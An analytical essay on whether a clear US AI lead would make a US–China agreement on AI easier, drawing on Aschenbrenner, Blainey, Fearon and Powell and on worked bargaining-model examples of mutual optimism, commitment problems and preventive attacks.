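# Whether a clear AI power asymmetry makes international agreement easier to reach

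## The claim and the ideas behind it

A power asymmetry in artificial intelligence (AI) exists when one state's AI would let it do much better than a rival if they failed to reach an agreement and either fought or kept racing without limits. Some writers and officials expect such an asymmetry to help diplomacy. They reason that once a rival can see that it will lose, it will accept restrictions on AI that it would have refused while it still hoped to win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey used the same logic in 1973 to argue that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength and end when they agree about it.

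### The deal from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the AI version in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable people, to overpower any state without it. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large, entrenched Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. He thinks automated research could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or a few months if progress were very fast, might matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He believes the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

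Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope for a safety treaty while the race is close. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear accidents will also see the advantage of a lead of a few months, and it will suspect that its rival sees it too. Either could sign a treaty, start a secret crash programme and take the lead. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. If both had gone down to zero, a small hidden arsenal would have given its owner a large advantage, and he thinks a close race in AI resembles that case.

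He sees a better chance of agreement if the United States and its allies hold a lead of, say, two years. When it becomes clear that the Americans will win decisively, "that's when we offer a deal to China" and other adversaries. The Americans would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept common safety norms and limits on the spread of the most dangerous systems. They would agree because they would know they could not win. The Americans would want a deal to avoid a standoff or a desperate attack on their AI facilities, and they could use some of their lead to make their systems safe.

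Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear order as a precedent. The United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, backed by American military power. That bargain dates from the 1960s, when several states already had the bomb. The closer parallel to one leader facing one rival is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and it reached no comparable deal with the Soviet Union in those years.

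Officials have since used a looser form of the argument. In May 2026, as American and Chinese delegations met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could discuss AI because "we are in the lead". David Lawder of Reuters reported that Bessent also gave the lead as the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails. The protocol under discussion was meant to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, which is much less than a nonproliferation regime. Bessent's condition was also weaker, because he spoke of being ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner's deal depends on the rival knowing that it will lose.

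### Blainey on how wars start and stop

In the late 1960s, a student leader urged Blainey, then professor of economic history at the University of Melbourne, to lecture on the causes of war. He agreed on condition that the class could discuss every war except the one in Vietnam, he recalled in a passage quoted in Paul Monk's *Blainey’s ‘quiet classic’ on war and peace* (Rationale Magazine, 2025). The resulting book, *The Causes of War*, was published in 1973, with further editions in 1977, 1988 and 2025. It covers three centuries of wars, from 1700 on, and gives as much attention to why peace begins as to why war does.

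Blainey compares diplomats to merchants bargaining over a border, a trading concession or a sphere of influence. The terms each state will accept depend on how well it thinks it would do in a war. When two governments both rate their chances highly, each asks for more than the other will concede, and the talks fail. The same confidence makes both willing to fight. He therefore rejects the claim that a breakdown in diplomacy led to a war, because he thinks this confidence caused both. Slantchev and Tarar, political scientists who have modelled the idea, quote its best-known formulation from the 1988 edition, that crises end in war because the sides hold "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power".

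Fighting then provides the measure of relative strength that the diplomats lacked. Victories and defeats bring the two sides' estimates together, and once the enemies agree about who is stronger, they can agree on terms. Blainey thinks nothing in peacetime does this as well. A country that lives beyond its means can see it in its monthly balance of payments, but a country that overrates its army may find out only by losing. He cites the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1904 that exact knowledge of comparative strength was the best way to prevent a war, but that often only the war itself could provide it.

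His claim about decisive victories follows from this. After a war with a clear winner, both sides roughly agree on their relative strength, even if they dispute the margin, while a stalemate leaves them without an answer to which is stronger. Blainey points to the inconclusive wars and short periods of peace of the eighteenth century. France and Austria fought an ineffectual war over the Polish succession, and within five years the War of the Austrian Succession had begun. The treaty that ended it in 1748 mostly restored the status quo, and a third general war came eight years later. The Peace of Amiens, which Britain and France signed in 1802 with France dominant on land and Britain at sea, lasted little more than a year. Long periods of peace followed the lopsided endings of 1815, 1871 and 1945. Blainey concludes that an even balance of power tends to lead to war, contrary to the traditional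 doctrine that it keeps the peace.

The historical pattern is less firm than this suggests. Blainey counts the First World War among the four most decisive general wars of the last three centuries, yet the peace after it lasted only two decades. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a largely admiring review of the 2025 edition, Lehmann calls the same war an indecisive defeat for Germany and cites the short peace as further proof of Blainey's rule. If readers can classify a war as decisive or indecisive after they know how long the peace lasted, the rule is hard to test on cases like this.

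Blainey's explanation for the interwar years is that Germany rearmed, and German estimates of German strength came to contradict those in Paris and London. He holds that agreement about strength rarely lasts a generation, because memories of the last war fade, new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat, alliances shift and technology changes. Changes in technology could therefore undermine an AI regime that is meant to last but founded on one moment of obvious superiority.

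### Bargaining range, private information, commitment

Political scientists have since restated Blainey's idea more exactly, usually in the vocabulary of Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A settlement is an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting or continuing to race, and the bargaining range is the set of all such agreements. The range exists because fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand to something close to whatever division of territory a war would probably produce. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on any settlement in this range.

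One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. Neither can take the other's word about these, because a government that admits weakness gets worse terms and one that bluffs may get better ones. The result can be mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. Blainey attributed much of this optimism to national moods and wishful thinking, but Fearon showed how rational leaders could fall into it too.

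Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the terms once it is stronger. This can happen even when both sides agree exactly about their current and future strength. No court has the power to enforce promises between states, so a state that expects to be weaker later has grounds to doubt any promise its rival will have the power to break. It may even prefer a preventive attack while it can still carry one out.

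Both obstacles appear in Aschenbrenner's essay, though he uses neither term. His objection to a treaty in a close race is a commitment problem, because each side could sign and then break out. His case for a deal from strength is Blainey's argument that a rival comes to terms when it stops expecting to win. A long lead might well remove the follower's temptation to cheat, since a secret programme that starts two years behind may never catch up. But it does not obviously make the leader's own promise of noninterference more credible, because a state able to disarm everyone else would keep that promise only as long as it chose to.

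### From a battle to a race

Blainey wrote about war, but two governments bargaining over AI may not intend to fight. If their talks fail, they are more likely to race without limits, each building the most capable systems it can as fast as it can and taking whatever advantage results. The theory still applies as long as racing, like war, harms both sides in ways an agreement would prevent. In Aschenbrenner's account, closely matched competitors have no time to check whether they can control what they are building, and every new weapon upsets deterrence again, so even the winner might regret the race. A government that thinks these dangers are slight will see less to gain from any deal, however far ahead or behind it is.

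The parallel between a war and an AI race is weak in places. A war ends with what Blainey calls a ledger of power, "duly audited and signed". A race doesn't establish which side is stronger until somebody uses the winning systems against somebody else, and by then it may be too late to bargain. Racing also changes the relative strength that diplomats are trying to measure. An estimate that was right in the spring may be wrong by the autumn, and either side may prefer to delay talks until its position improves. A race can also still turn into a battle. Aschenbrenner expects a limited period in which those behind could still disable the leader's computing clusters, and he expects them to have a strong incentive to try.

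### A large lead and a clear one

Relative strength here means how well each side would do if bargaining failed and force or an unrestrained race settled the matter. Asymmetry is a large difference in relative strength, whether or not both sides recognise it. Clarity means that both sides hold nearly the same estimate of relative strength, whether it is equal or unequal. Blainey says that how national leaders think power is distributed matters more than how it really is. But his favourite cases do not separate clarity from asymmetry, because a crushing victory produces both. In 1815 and 1945 the winners were far stronger and everybody knew it, so those cases cannot show which of the two kept the peace.

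The balance of power can also be clear when neither side is stronger. The superpowers of the 1980s were roughly equal in nuclear arms, and each knew the other could destroy it. Blainey's theory predicts peace in this case too. According to the Hoover Institution's review of his book, he thought a heavily armed world was likely to stay at peace as long as no superpower believed it could win by using its weapons.

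States with very unequal power have still gone to war when they disagreed about how the fighting would go. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, lists wars in which one side was undoubtedly stronger militarily: the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939, and the United States against Japan in 1941 and against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. By a standard index of material capabilities, the stronger state in these pairs had at least three times the resources of the weaker, and in one case 77 times. Russia had about five times Ukraine's resources before the invasion of 2022. Debs builds a formal model of such wars and applies it to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945. In the model, the strong side hopes its enemy will collapse in the first round, while the weak side hopes to survive that round and then outlast the strong side's will to continue. Both governments can hold these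 hopes at the same time and still be perfectly rational.

A list of wars shows that two sides can disagree widely on the question that matters for bargaining even when one has a large and obvious advantage in resources. It cannot show that asymmetry makes agreement less likely, because it leaves out the unequal pairs that settled without fighting.

### What the two sides would have to agree on

An AI lead is the gap between one state's most capable AI and its nearest rival's, measured in months or in points on a test scale. For a lead to be clear in the sense that Aschenbrenner's deal requires, both governments would have to agree on who is ahead and by how much, how the gap is likely to change, and how much power it gives the leading state.

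The present gap looks like the easiest to measure. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the Chinese model Yi-Large to be in GPT-4's class on a public ranking of chatbots, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Such comparisons can be used to estimate a lead in months, but only between systems that outsiders can try. A laboratory or defence ministry may have a better system that it has shown to nobody, in which case the estimate would be wrong.

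Governments that agree about the present gap can still disagree about how it will change. Aschenbrenner did not take the American lead for granted. He thought that Western laboratories' better algorithms might soon give them as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he also thought that China would steal those algorithms unless the laboratories tightened their security, and that it could outbuild the United States in electricity, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A Chinese official who read the same facts could reasonably decide to wait for better terms. Theft would make agreement even harder, because China would know that the gap had closed and the United States might not.

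Even if American and Chinese officials agree that American models are eight months ahead and will stay eight months ahead, they may disagree about what that lead is worth. The Americans might regard it as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The Chinese might think it gives the Americans somewhat better software but leaves China's missiles and factories unaffected. Fearon accepts that military analysts in different states may judge the effect of a new technology differently, though he does not count such differences as strictly rational, and no army has yet fought with or against superintelligence. Blainey's list of what leaders weigh when they judge their strength includes military force, the likely behaviour of outside powers, unity at home, memories of earlier wars and the economy's capacity to sustain a long war. AI might transform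 some of these and barely affect others, and models' test scores don't measure how much it would change each one.

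## How agreement about strength makes room for a settlement

Fearon turned Blainey's comparison of diplomats to merchants into a few lines of arithmetic that show what two governments must agree on, and how closely, before any deal can satisfy both.

### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting loses A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. A can therefore expect p − cA from a war, and it will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so the most it will let A have is p + cB. Both sides prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. The distance between these limits is cA + cB, the combined loss from the war, which is always above zero.

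Suppose governments A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If both think A would win with probability 0.7, A expects 60 from fighting (70 minus 10) and B expects 20 (30 minus 10). Both would therefore accept any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80. If both think the chances are even, that range is 40 to 60. It is just as wide because a change in A's probability of winning moves both limits by the same amount.

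If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A wants at least 70 and B will concede at most 60, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the total costs as a share of the prize. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs are 20 out of 100, or 0.2. A small amount of mutual optimism therefore still leaves room for a deal. In this example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances can add up to as much as 1.2 before that room disappears.

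| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 70% | 60 | 80 | 60 to 80 |
| 100% | 100% | 90 | 100 | 90 to 100 |
| 80% | 50% | 70 | 60 | none |
| 95% | 70% | 85 | 80 | none |
| 60% | 80% | 50 | 90 | 50 to 90 |

In this model, agreement about relative strength makes a settlement possible, and the asymmetry itself affects only the terms. If A puts its chance of winning at 95% and B puts A's chance at 70%, both agree that A is much stronger, but they still have no deal. Disagreement can even help when each side rates its own chances lower than its rival does, as in the last row, because the range of possible settlements is then wider than if they agreed.

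The range shrinks but does not disappear when A is certain to win. It shrinks because B cannot concede more than the whole prize. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that even a state sure to lose a war may keep something, since its opponent would still have to pay to fight it. This might give the winner of an AI race a reason to share some of the benefits.

Asymmetry might also help indirectly, by limiting how far the two sides can disagree. If both accept that A's chance is at least 80%, their estimates can differ by at most 20 points, which is too little to rule out a deal in this example. The same would be true if both accepted that A's chance was between 40% and 60%.

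### Stakes, costs and untested technology

Fearon's result assumes that neither government likes to gamble, and that the two can divide what is at stake finely enough to find a share inside the range. He thinks states can usually get around an indivisible prize with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Many limits on AI look divisible too, since negotiators can adjust a cap on computing power or the number of inspections. Being first to superintelligence would be harder to divide if whoever got there first could dictate everything else.

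The costs in the formula are relative to the value of winning. If the prize were 1,000 and the costs still 10 each, a disagreement of more than two percentage points would prevent a deal. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a state that expects superintelligence to let it dominate all rivals would see the prize as very large. Fear of the race itself makes a deal easier, because it raises the expected costs. With a prize of 100 and costs of 50 each, two governments that were both certain of winning could still accept an even split. Evidence that an unrestrained race would be disastrous for everyone might therefore help a settlement as much as evidence about who is ahead.

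Slantchev extends the model to cases where the two sides disagree about which of two situations they are in. For AI, the question might be whether a lead is decisive. Suppose A would win with probability 95% if its lead is decisive and 55% if it is not. A is 90% sure that it is decisive, and B is only 30% sure. The gap between their estimates of A's chance is the difference in their confidence (0.6) times the difference a decisive lead would make (0.4), or 0.24. This exceeds the costs of 0.2, so they cannot reach a deal, even if they agree on how many months ahead A is. If whether the lead is decisive changed A's chance by only 10 points, no difference of opinion about it could prevent a deal. As an example of something that can make war more likely, Slantchev gives an untested technology that might bring a decisive advantage.

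### When agreement about strength is not enough

Fearon found Blainey's argument incomplete, because two governments may agree about who would win while one of them does not know how much the other minds the losses from fighting.

Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 70%, and A would suffer losses of 10 in a war. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's losses would be 20 and a 20% chance that they would be only 10. A could demand 80, which B would accept either way, or 90, which B would accept only if its losses would be 20. The higher demand brings A 84 on average (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60), so A makes it and runs a one-in-five risk of war. A state with an obvious AI lead could take the same gamble if it did not know how much hardship its rival would bear to avoid a humiliating deal.

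Fearon's arithmetic also describes a single moment, and a deal that suits both sides today may fail if they expect their relative strength to change.

### Why governments do not tell each other the truth

Both governments could avoid a needless war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff for better terms. If A asks how hard B would fight, and demands less after a fierce answer, B does best to give a fierce answer whatever the truth is, so A learns nothing from it. On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon thinks warnings like this had little effect in Berlin because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to bluff.

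A government can make itself more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. But such signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

Some governments hide their strength, even though appearing weak can make a rival less willing to bargain. In 1903 Russia refused any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria because its leaders expected Japan, as the weaker side, to settle for less. In 1904 they believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. It could not easily correct the impression of asymmetry without helping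 Russia prepare.

China faced a similar choice in 1950, when American leaders were deciding whether to invade North Korea. The Americans searched from the air for Chinese troop movements, watched for war preparations in Beijing and questioned allies who had links to China. They found nothing and crossed the 38th parallel. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers entered North Korea in secret, marching only at night. Slantchev thinks the Americans would have stayed out if they had seen this army. But China could not be sure of that, and it had no air force to protect the troops if the Americans bombed them instead.

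### Can both sides rationally expect to do well?

Even if governments lie, each can watch what the other does. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that this is enough to stop rational governments from fighting out of mutual optimism. They explain why with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. The two then announce simultaneously whether they will bet on having the higher number. If both agree to bet, each also pays a small fee.

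Suppose each player thinks only about their own roll and bets on a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob does this, Alice can at best tie when she rolls a 4, so she should decline. Bob can work this out too, so neither player bets on a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so neither should bet on that either. A 6 can then only tie with another 6, and a tie still costs the fee, so neither player should ever bet.

Fey and Ramsay think governments with secret information about their armies should reason in the same way. If a rival is willing to fight, it has probably learned something encouraging, so each side should lower its estimate of its own chances until one of them prefers to settle. They prove that war cannot occur in games where both sides must choose it and either can have a negotiated settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on how the talks came about. The governments must also start with the same beliefs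 before they receive their secret information. The result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if they start with different beliefs. That exception could be important for AI, because nobody has experience of superintelligence from which to form a common view of its value.

Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that a crisis is not like a bet. Someone offered a bet can refuse it and keep her money, but a state that dislikes its chances in a war cannot keep the peace on whatever terms it likes, because its rival may prefer to attack. In one of their examples, war is worth 1/4 to one side and the settlement is worth 1/5. That side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate.

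In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, a state that is satisfied with the status quo makes a single offer to a challenger without knowing whether the challenger is strong or weak. Suppose again that the prize is 100 and war costs each side 10, and that the challenger would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. Either would accept an offer of 60, but only a weak one would accept 20. The low offer is better for the state on average if it thinks the challenger is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. War follows when the state is optimistic enough to offer 20 and the challenger is in fact strong. Unlike a bet on the dice, a threat to fight does not show that the challenger is strong, because a weak one might bluff to get better terms.

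Fey and Ramsay had objected to models like this. They argue that once the challenger refuses an offer, the other side knows the challenger is strong and would gladly offer more, so they blame the war on a rule that prevents last-minute talks. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the other side may still be quite optimistic after a refusal if the challenger could have three or more levels of strength. They add that a state that could always prevent an attack by reopening talks would never have to concede anything.

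In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) then examined games in which either side can start a war alone. They found that war and mutual optimism could each occur without the other. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may be on when both are there, but either can switch it on alone. They also argue that Slantchev and Tarar stretched the definition of optimism, since only the challenger in their model has private information.

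In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) suggests how both sides could stay optimistic while watching each other. A government may want to fight because it has good information about its chances, or because it cares enough about the issue to fight at poor odds. Its rival cannot tell which, so the rival has less reason to lower the estimate of its own chances. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs thinks Russian officials probably lacked confidence in victory but were determined to fight.

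An AI race is more like a crisis than a dice game, because either government can race alone and neither can stop the other just by asking for talks. A decision to keep racing is also hard to interpret, since a follower might have a secret breakthrough or might fear what the leader will do. If Fey and Ramsay are right that one side's optimism can be enough to cause a war, then convincing the follower that it is behind may not be enough for a settlement, because an overconfident leader could still demand too much.

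### What fighting reveals

In Blainey's account, war itself resolves conflicting estimates of strength, and later theorists have tried to explain how. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, notes that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, although both could go on fighting. He therefore treats war as part of bargaining rather than an alternative to it. Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, began to extend a model in which battles also use up each side's limited resources, so fighting can change relative strength as well as reveal it.

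Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models two states that take turns making offers and fight a battle after every refusal. One state knows its chance of winning each battle. The other has to infer that chance from the results, which nobody can fake, and from its opponent's offers and refusals, which might be meant to mislead. The two can make peace once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, even if neither is sure of winning. A weak state can gain from a short war if its stronger opponent slightly overrates it.

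In the earlier example, government A was 90% sure that its lead was decisive, and government B was 30% sure. Suppose A would win 60% of battles if its lead is decisive and 40% if it is not. After one victory for A, A's confidence rises to 93% and B's to 39%. After two, they are at 95% and 49%, which is close enough for a deal if the costs of further fighting are the same as before. But battles are noisy evidence. If A lost the first one by bad luck, the figures would fall to 86% and 22%, and the two sides would be further apart than when they started.

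Slantchev originally found that the uninformed state learned more from the bargaining than from the battles. He later withdrew the proof behind one of his main results in a correction with the same title as the original paper, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2006). In the corrected version, a moderately strong state that is patient enough may imitate a very strong one by making offers it knows the other side will refuse. The other side then cannot tell from those offers which type of state it faces, though it may still learn this from how the state responds to its own offer.

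### Learning without a war

A substitute for battle in an AI race would need results that both governments could see, that neither could fake, and that depended on whatever the two sides disagree about. Public tests of AI models may meet the first two conditions, but they often fail the third. If A's model would get the same score whether or not A's lead was decisive, the score should leave A still 90% sure that the lead is decisive and B still 30% sure.

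Slantchev suggests that military exercises and public debates over budgets can sometimes show a country's strength in peacetime, because a badly trained army performs badly in exercises and a divided country argues. Spending on chips and data centres is a rough equivalent for AI. It is expensive to fake, but it shows how much a country invests in AI, not what that investment produces.

Demonstrating what the systems can do in a conflict would be more informative. The two governments could, for instance, watch their AI systems attack and defend a specially built computer network. The leader might refuse for the same reason that China hid its army in 1950. If it showed how it could break into a military network, its rival could fix the weakness. A test network that did not resemble any real one would reveal fewer secrets, but the loser could more easily dismiss the result. Real cyberattacks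 would be harder to dismiss, but they would bring back some of the damage and danger of war.

Negotiations might themselves reveal something about each side's strength. In Slantchev's model, refusing an offer can be a sign of strength because it leads to another damaging battle, which a weaker state has more reason to avoid. But refusing an AI deal may do little harm for months or years, especially to a government that expects to catch up. The leading state could then have a generous offer refused and still not know whether its rival was strong, determined or just waiting.

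## Why a known and growing lead can still prevent a settlement

A follower that expects to fall further behind cannot strengthen its position by refusing a deal and waiting, as it could if it expected to catch up, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that such a war can happen even if both governments know everything about each other's strength, losses and aims.

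### Powell's condition

In Powell's model, two states must divide a new prize each period, and either can start a war at any time. A war destroys part of what there is to divide but permanently settles who gets the rest.

Suppose one of the states is growing stronger. To avoid a war now, it must give its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting. It can hand over all of the present prize and promise shares of later ones. But once it is stronger, nobody can make it keep that promise, and it will refuse any division that leaves it with less than it could get from a war. The rival knows this in advance. If the present prize and the most the rising state can credibly promise for later are worth less than what the rival could get by fighting now, the rival attacks.

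Powell writes the condition for war as follows:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, B is the value of all present and future prizes, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period relative to this one. The left side is how much strength the rising state gains from one period to the next. The right side is what peace would save, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states would get from a war today. War follows when the rising state's gain is larger than the amount peace would save.

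### A four-period example

Suppose a leader and a follower have 100 to divide in each of four periods, and care about each period equally. Each side loses 10 if they fight a war, and the winner takes everything not yet divided. The follower has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period on.

Fighting now is worth 150 to the follower (0.4 × 400 − 10). If the follower keeps the peace, the leader can give it all of the first 100. A later war over the remaining 300 would be worth only 20 to the follower (0.1 × 300 − 10), so the leader need not offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth 120 to the follower, so it fights. Even if the follower could bargain for more later, the leader would never leave it more than 40 of the last 300, because the leader could get 260 by fighting. The follower would then get at most 140 from peace, which is still less than 150.

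No deal holds, even though both governments know every number and both could gain from an agreement. War gives the leader 230 and the follower 150. A split of 240 and 160 would be better for both, but the leader would not stick to it once it was stronger. Powell's inequality is met because the amount the leader can secure by fighting rises by 30, from 230 to 260, while peace saves only 20.

The table compares this with three other cases. The best peaceful offer is all of the first 100 plus what the follower could get from a war in the next period.

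| Follower's chance of winning | Value to it of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% now, 10% from the next period on | 150 | 120 | no deal |
| 40% now, 25% from the next period on | 150 | 165 | deal possible |
| 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in turn | 150 | 180 | deal possible |
| 10% from the start | 30 | 120 | deal easy |

A deal is still possible if the fall is only to 25%, or if the full fall to 10% takes three periods instead of one. With the slower fall, the leader could give the follower 70, 50, 30 and finally nothing, and the follower would never do better by fighting.

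When both sides know that power has shifted, a settlement is easier to reach, but knowing that a shift is coming can make one impossible. Once the shift is over, as after one of Blainey's decisive victories, the follower will settle for as little as 30 of the 400. In the first row, the follower ends up just as weak and both sides are just as sure of it, but they know one period too early, before the shift has happened. A follower that wrongly expected its chance to stay at 40% would have accepted 40 in the first period and kept the peace.

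The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. In a version of Powell's model with no last period and very patient states, a war that destroyed a tenth of the prize would be worth fighting to prevent any shift of more than about 11 percentage points. If the war destroyed half the prize, no shift would be large enough to make it worth fighting.

### Wars between sides that understand each other

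Powell thinks that ignorance about the enemy is a poor explanation for some wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who studied these wars, believes that after a few years each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and determination. If agreement about strength were enough to end a war, many of these would have ended sooner.

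Powell also points to Britain in the 1930s. The British did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain of his aims and less willing to settle. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Neville Chamberlain that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

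Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that Powell's argument is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the problem that started the war. They think theories of this kind therefore fail a standard that Blainey set for explanations of war. The four-period example avoids this difficulty by assuming that one war settles everything, but an attack on an AI project might not. If the leader could rebuild its data centres in a year, an attack would only delay it, and the follower would have less reason to attack.

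### The danger before the lead becomes decisive

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win. The offer would rest on a forecast, so it fits the first row of the table better than the last. China would learn that it was going to lose while it could still try to prevent it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect an attack by a rival. People who favour a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would regard the project as a threat to its survival, especially if it expected to lose its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the project was complete, and might hope that a limited cyber or conventional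 attack on data centres and chip factories would remove the lead without starting a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions in which a state could race without much risk of war: its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they can win. They consider secrecy unlikely to work because the project would have to be so large. The third exception reverses the usual role of mutual optimism. Two governments that both expect to win may refuse to sign anything, but neither has a reason to bomb the other's data centres. An unmistakable American lead would end China's optimism and so remove this protection against attack.

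China's leaders may not yet see such a threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, and questions whether American projects are secure enough to prevent this. But it adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr's essay for the research organisation RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise finds that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This scepticism makes an attack less likely, but it also gives China little reason to accept a deal on American terms. Evidence strong enough to change its leaders' minds would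 give them reason both to negotiate and to attack.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines what might lead a state to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It concludes that war is unlikely in all three scenarios it considers, but that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is somewhat more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

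This result fits Powell's logic, because the declining side can be the stronger one. Suppose the leader in the four-period example would win a war now with probability 0.9, but the follower is about to catch up and make the chances even. Fighting now is worth 350 to the leader, while the best peace it can hope for is worth 260. An obvious lead is also dangerous when both sides expect it to disappear.

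The leader might even consider war because staying ahead is expensive. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union by always being ready to do it greater damage than it could do in return. But if the expense went on indefinitely, he wrote, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some kind of dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell models this as a separate cause of war, in which a state compares the expense of deterring its rival forever with the expected losses from one attempt to eliminate it. An open-ended AI race could present the leader with a similar choice.

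Fearon questions whether the shift would be large enough to fight over. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would depend on an enormous number of things going right, and nobody could test it beforehand. If the leader built a near-perfect missile defence, its rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Even a state with a huge battlefield advantage would take a terrible risk by invading a nuclear power. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first justifies neither an intensive arms race nor a preventive attack.

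If he is right, a preventive war makes little sense, but negotiating from strength also looks less promising. A follower that can still destroy several of the leader's cities can refuse any terms that threaten its vital interests, however far behind it is in AI. The lead needed to make the follower accept the leader's terms may be close in size to the lead that would tempt it to attack.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same collection, emphasises that political leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared a disarming strike could attack to prevent it, even if such a strike were unrealistic. The leading state can rely on Fearon's argument for its safety only if the follower's generals also accept it.

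### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In the four-period example, the follower's chances fall automatically, as if the leader's economy were just growing faster. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power happen because a government decides to invest in weapons. They find that peace prevails if the government's rival can see the investment perfectly, because the government knows that investing would provoke a preventive war and so does not invest.

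In the example, if the leader starts a programme that will cut the follower's chance to 10%, and the follower sees this, the follower attacks and the leader ends up with 230. If the leader does not start the programme, the follower's chance stays at 40%, and the leader can keep the peace by giving the follower 40 now and 110 later, which leaves 250 for itself.

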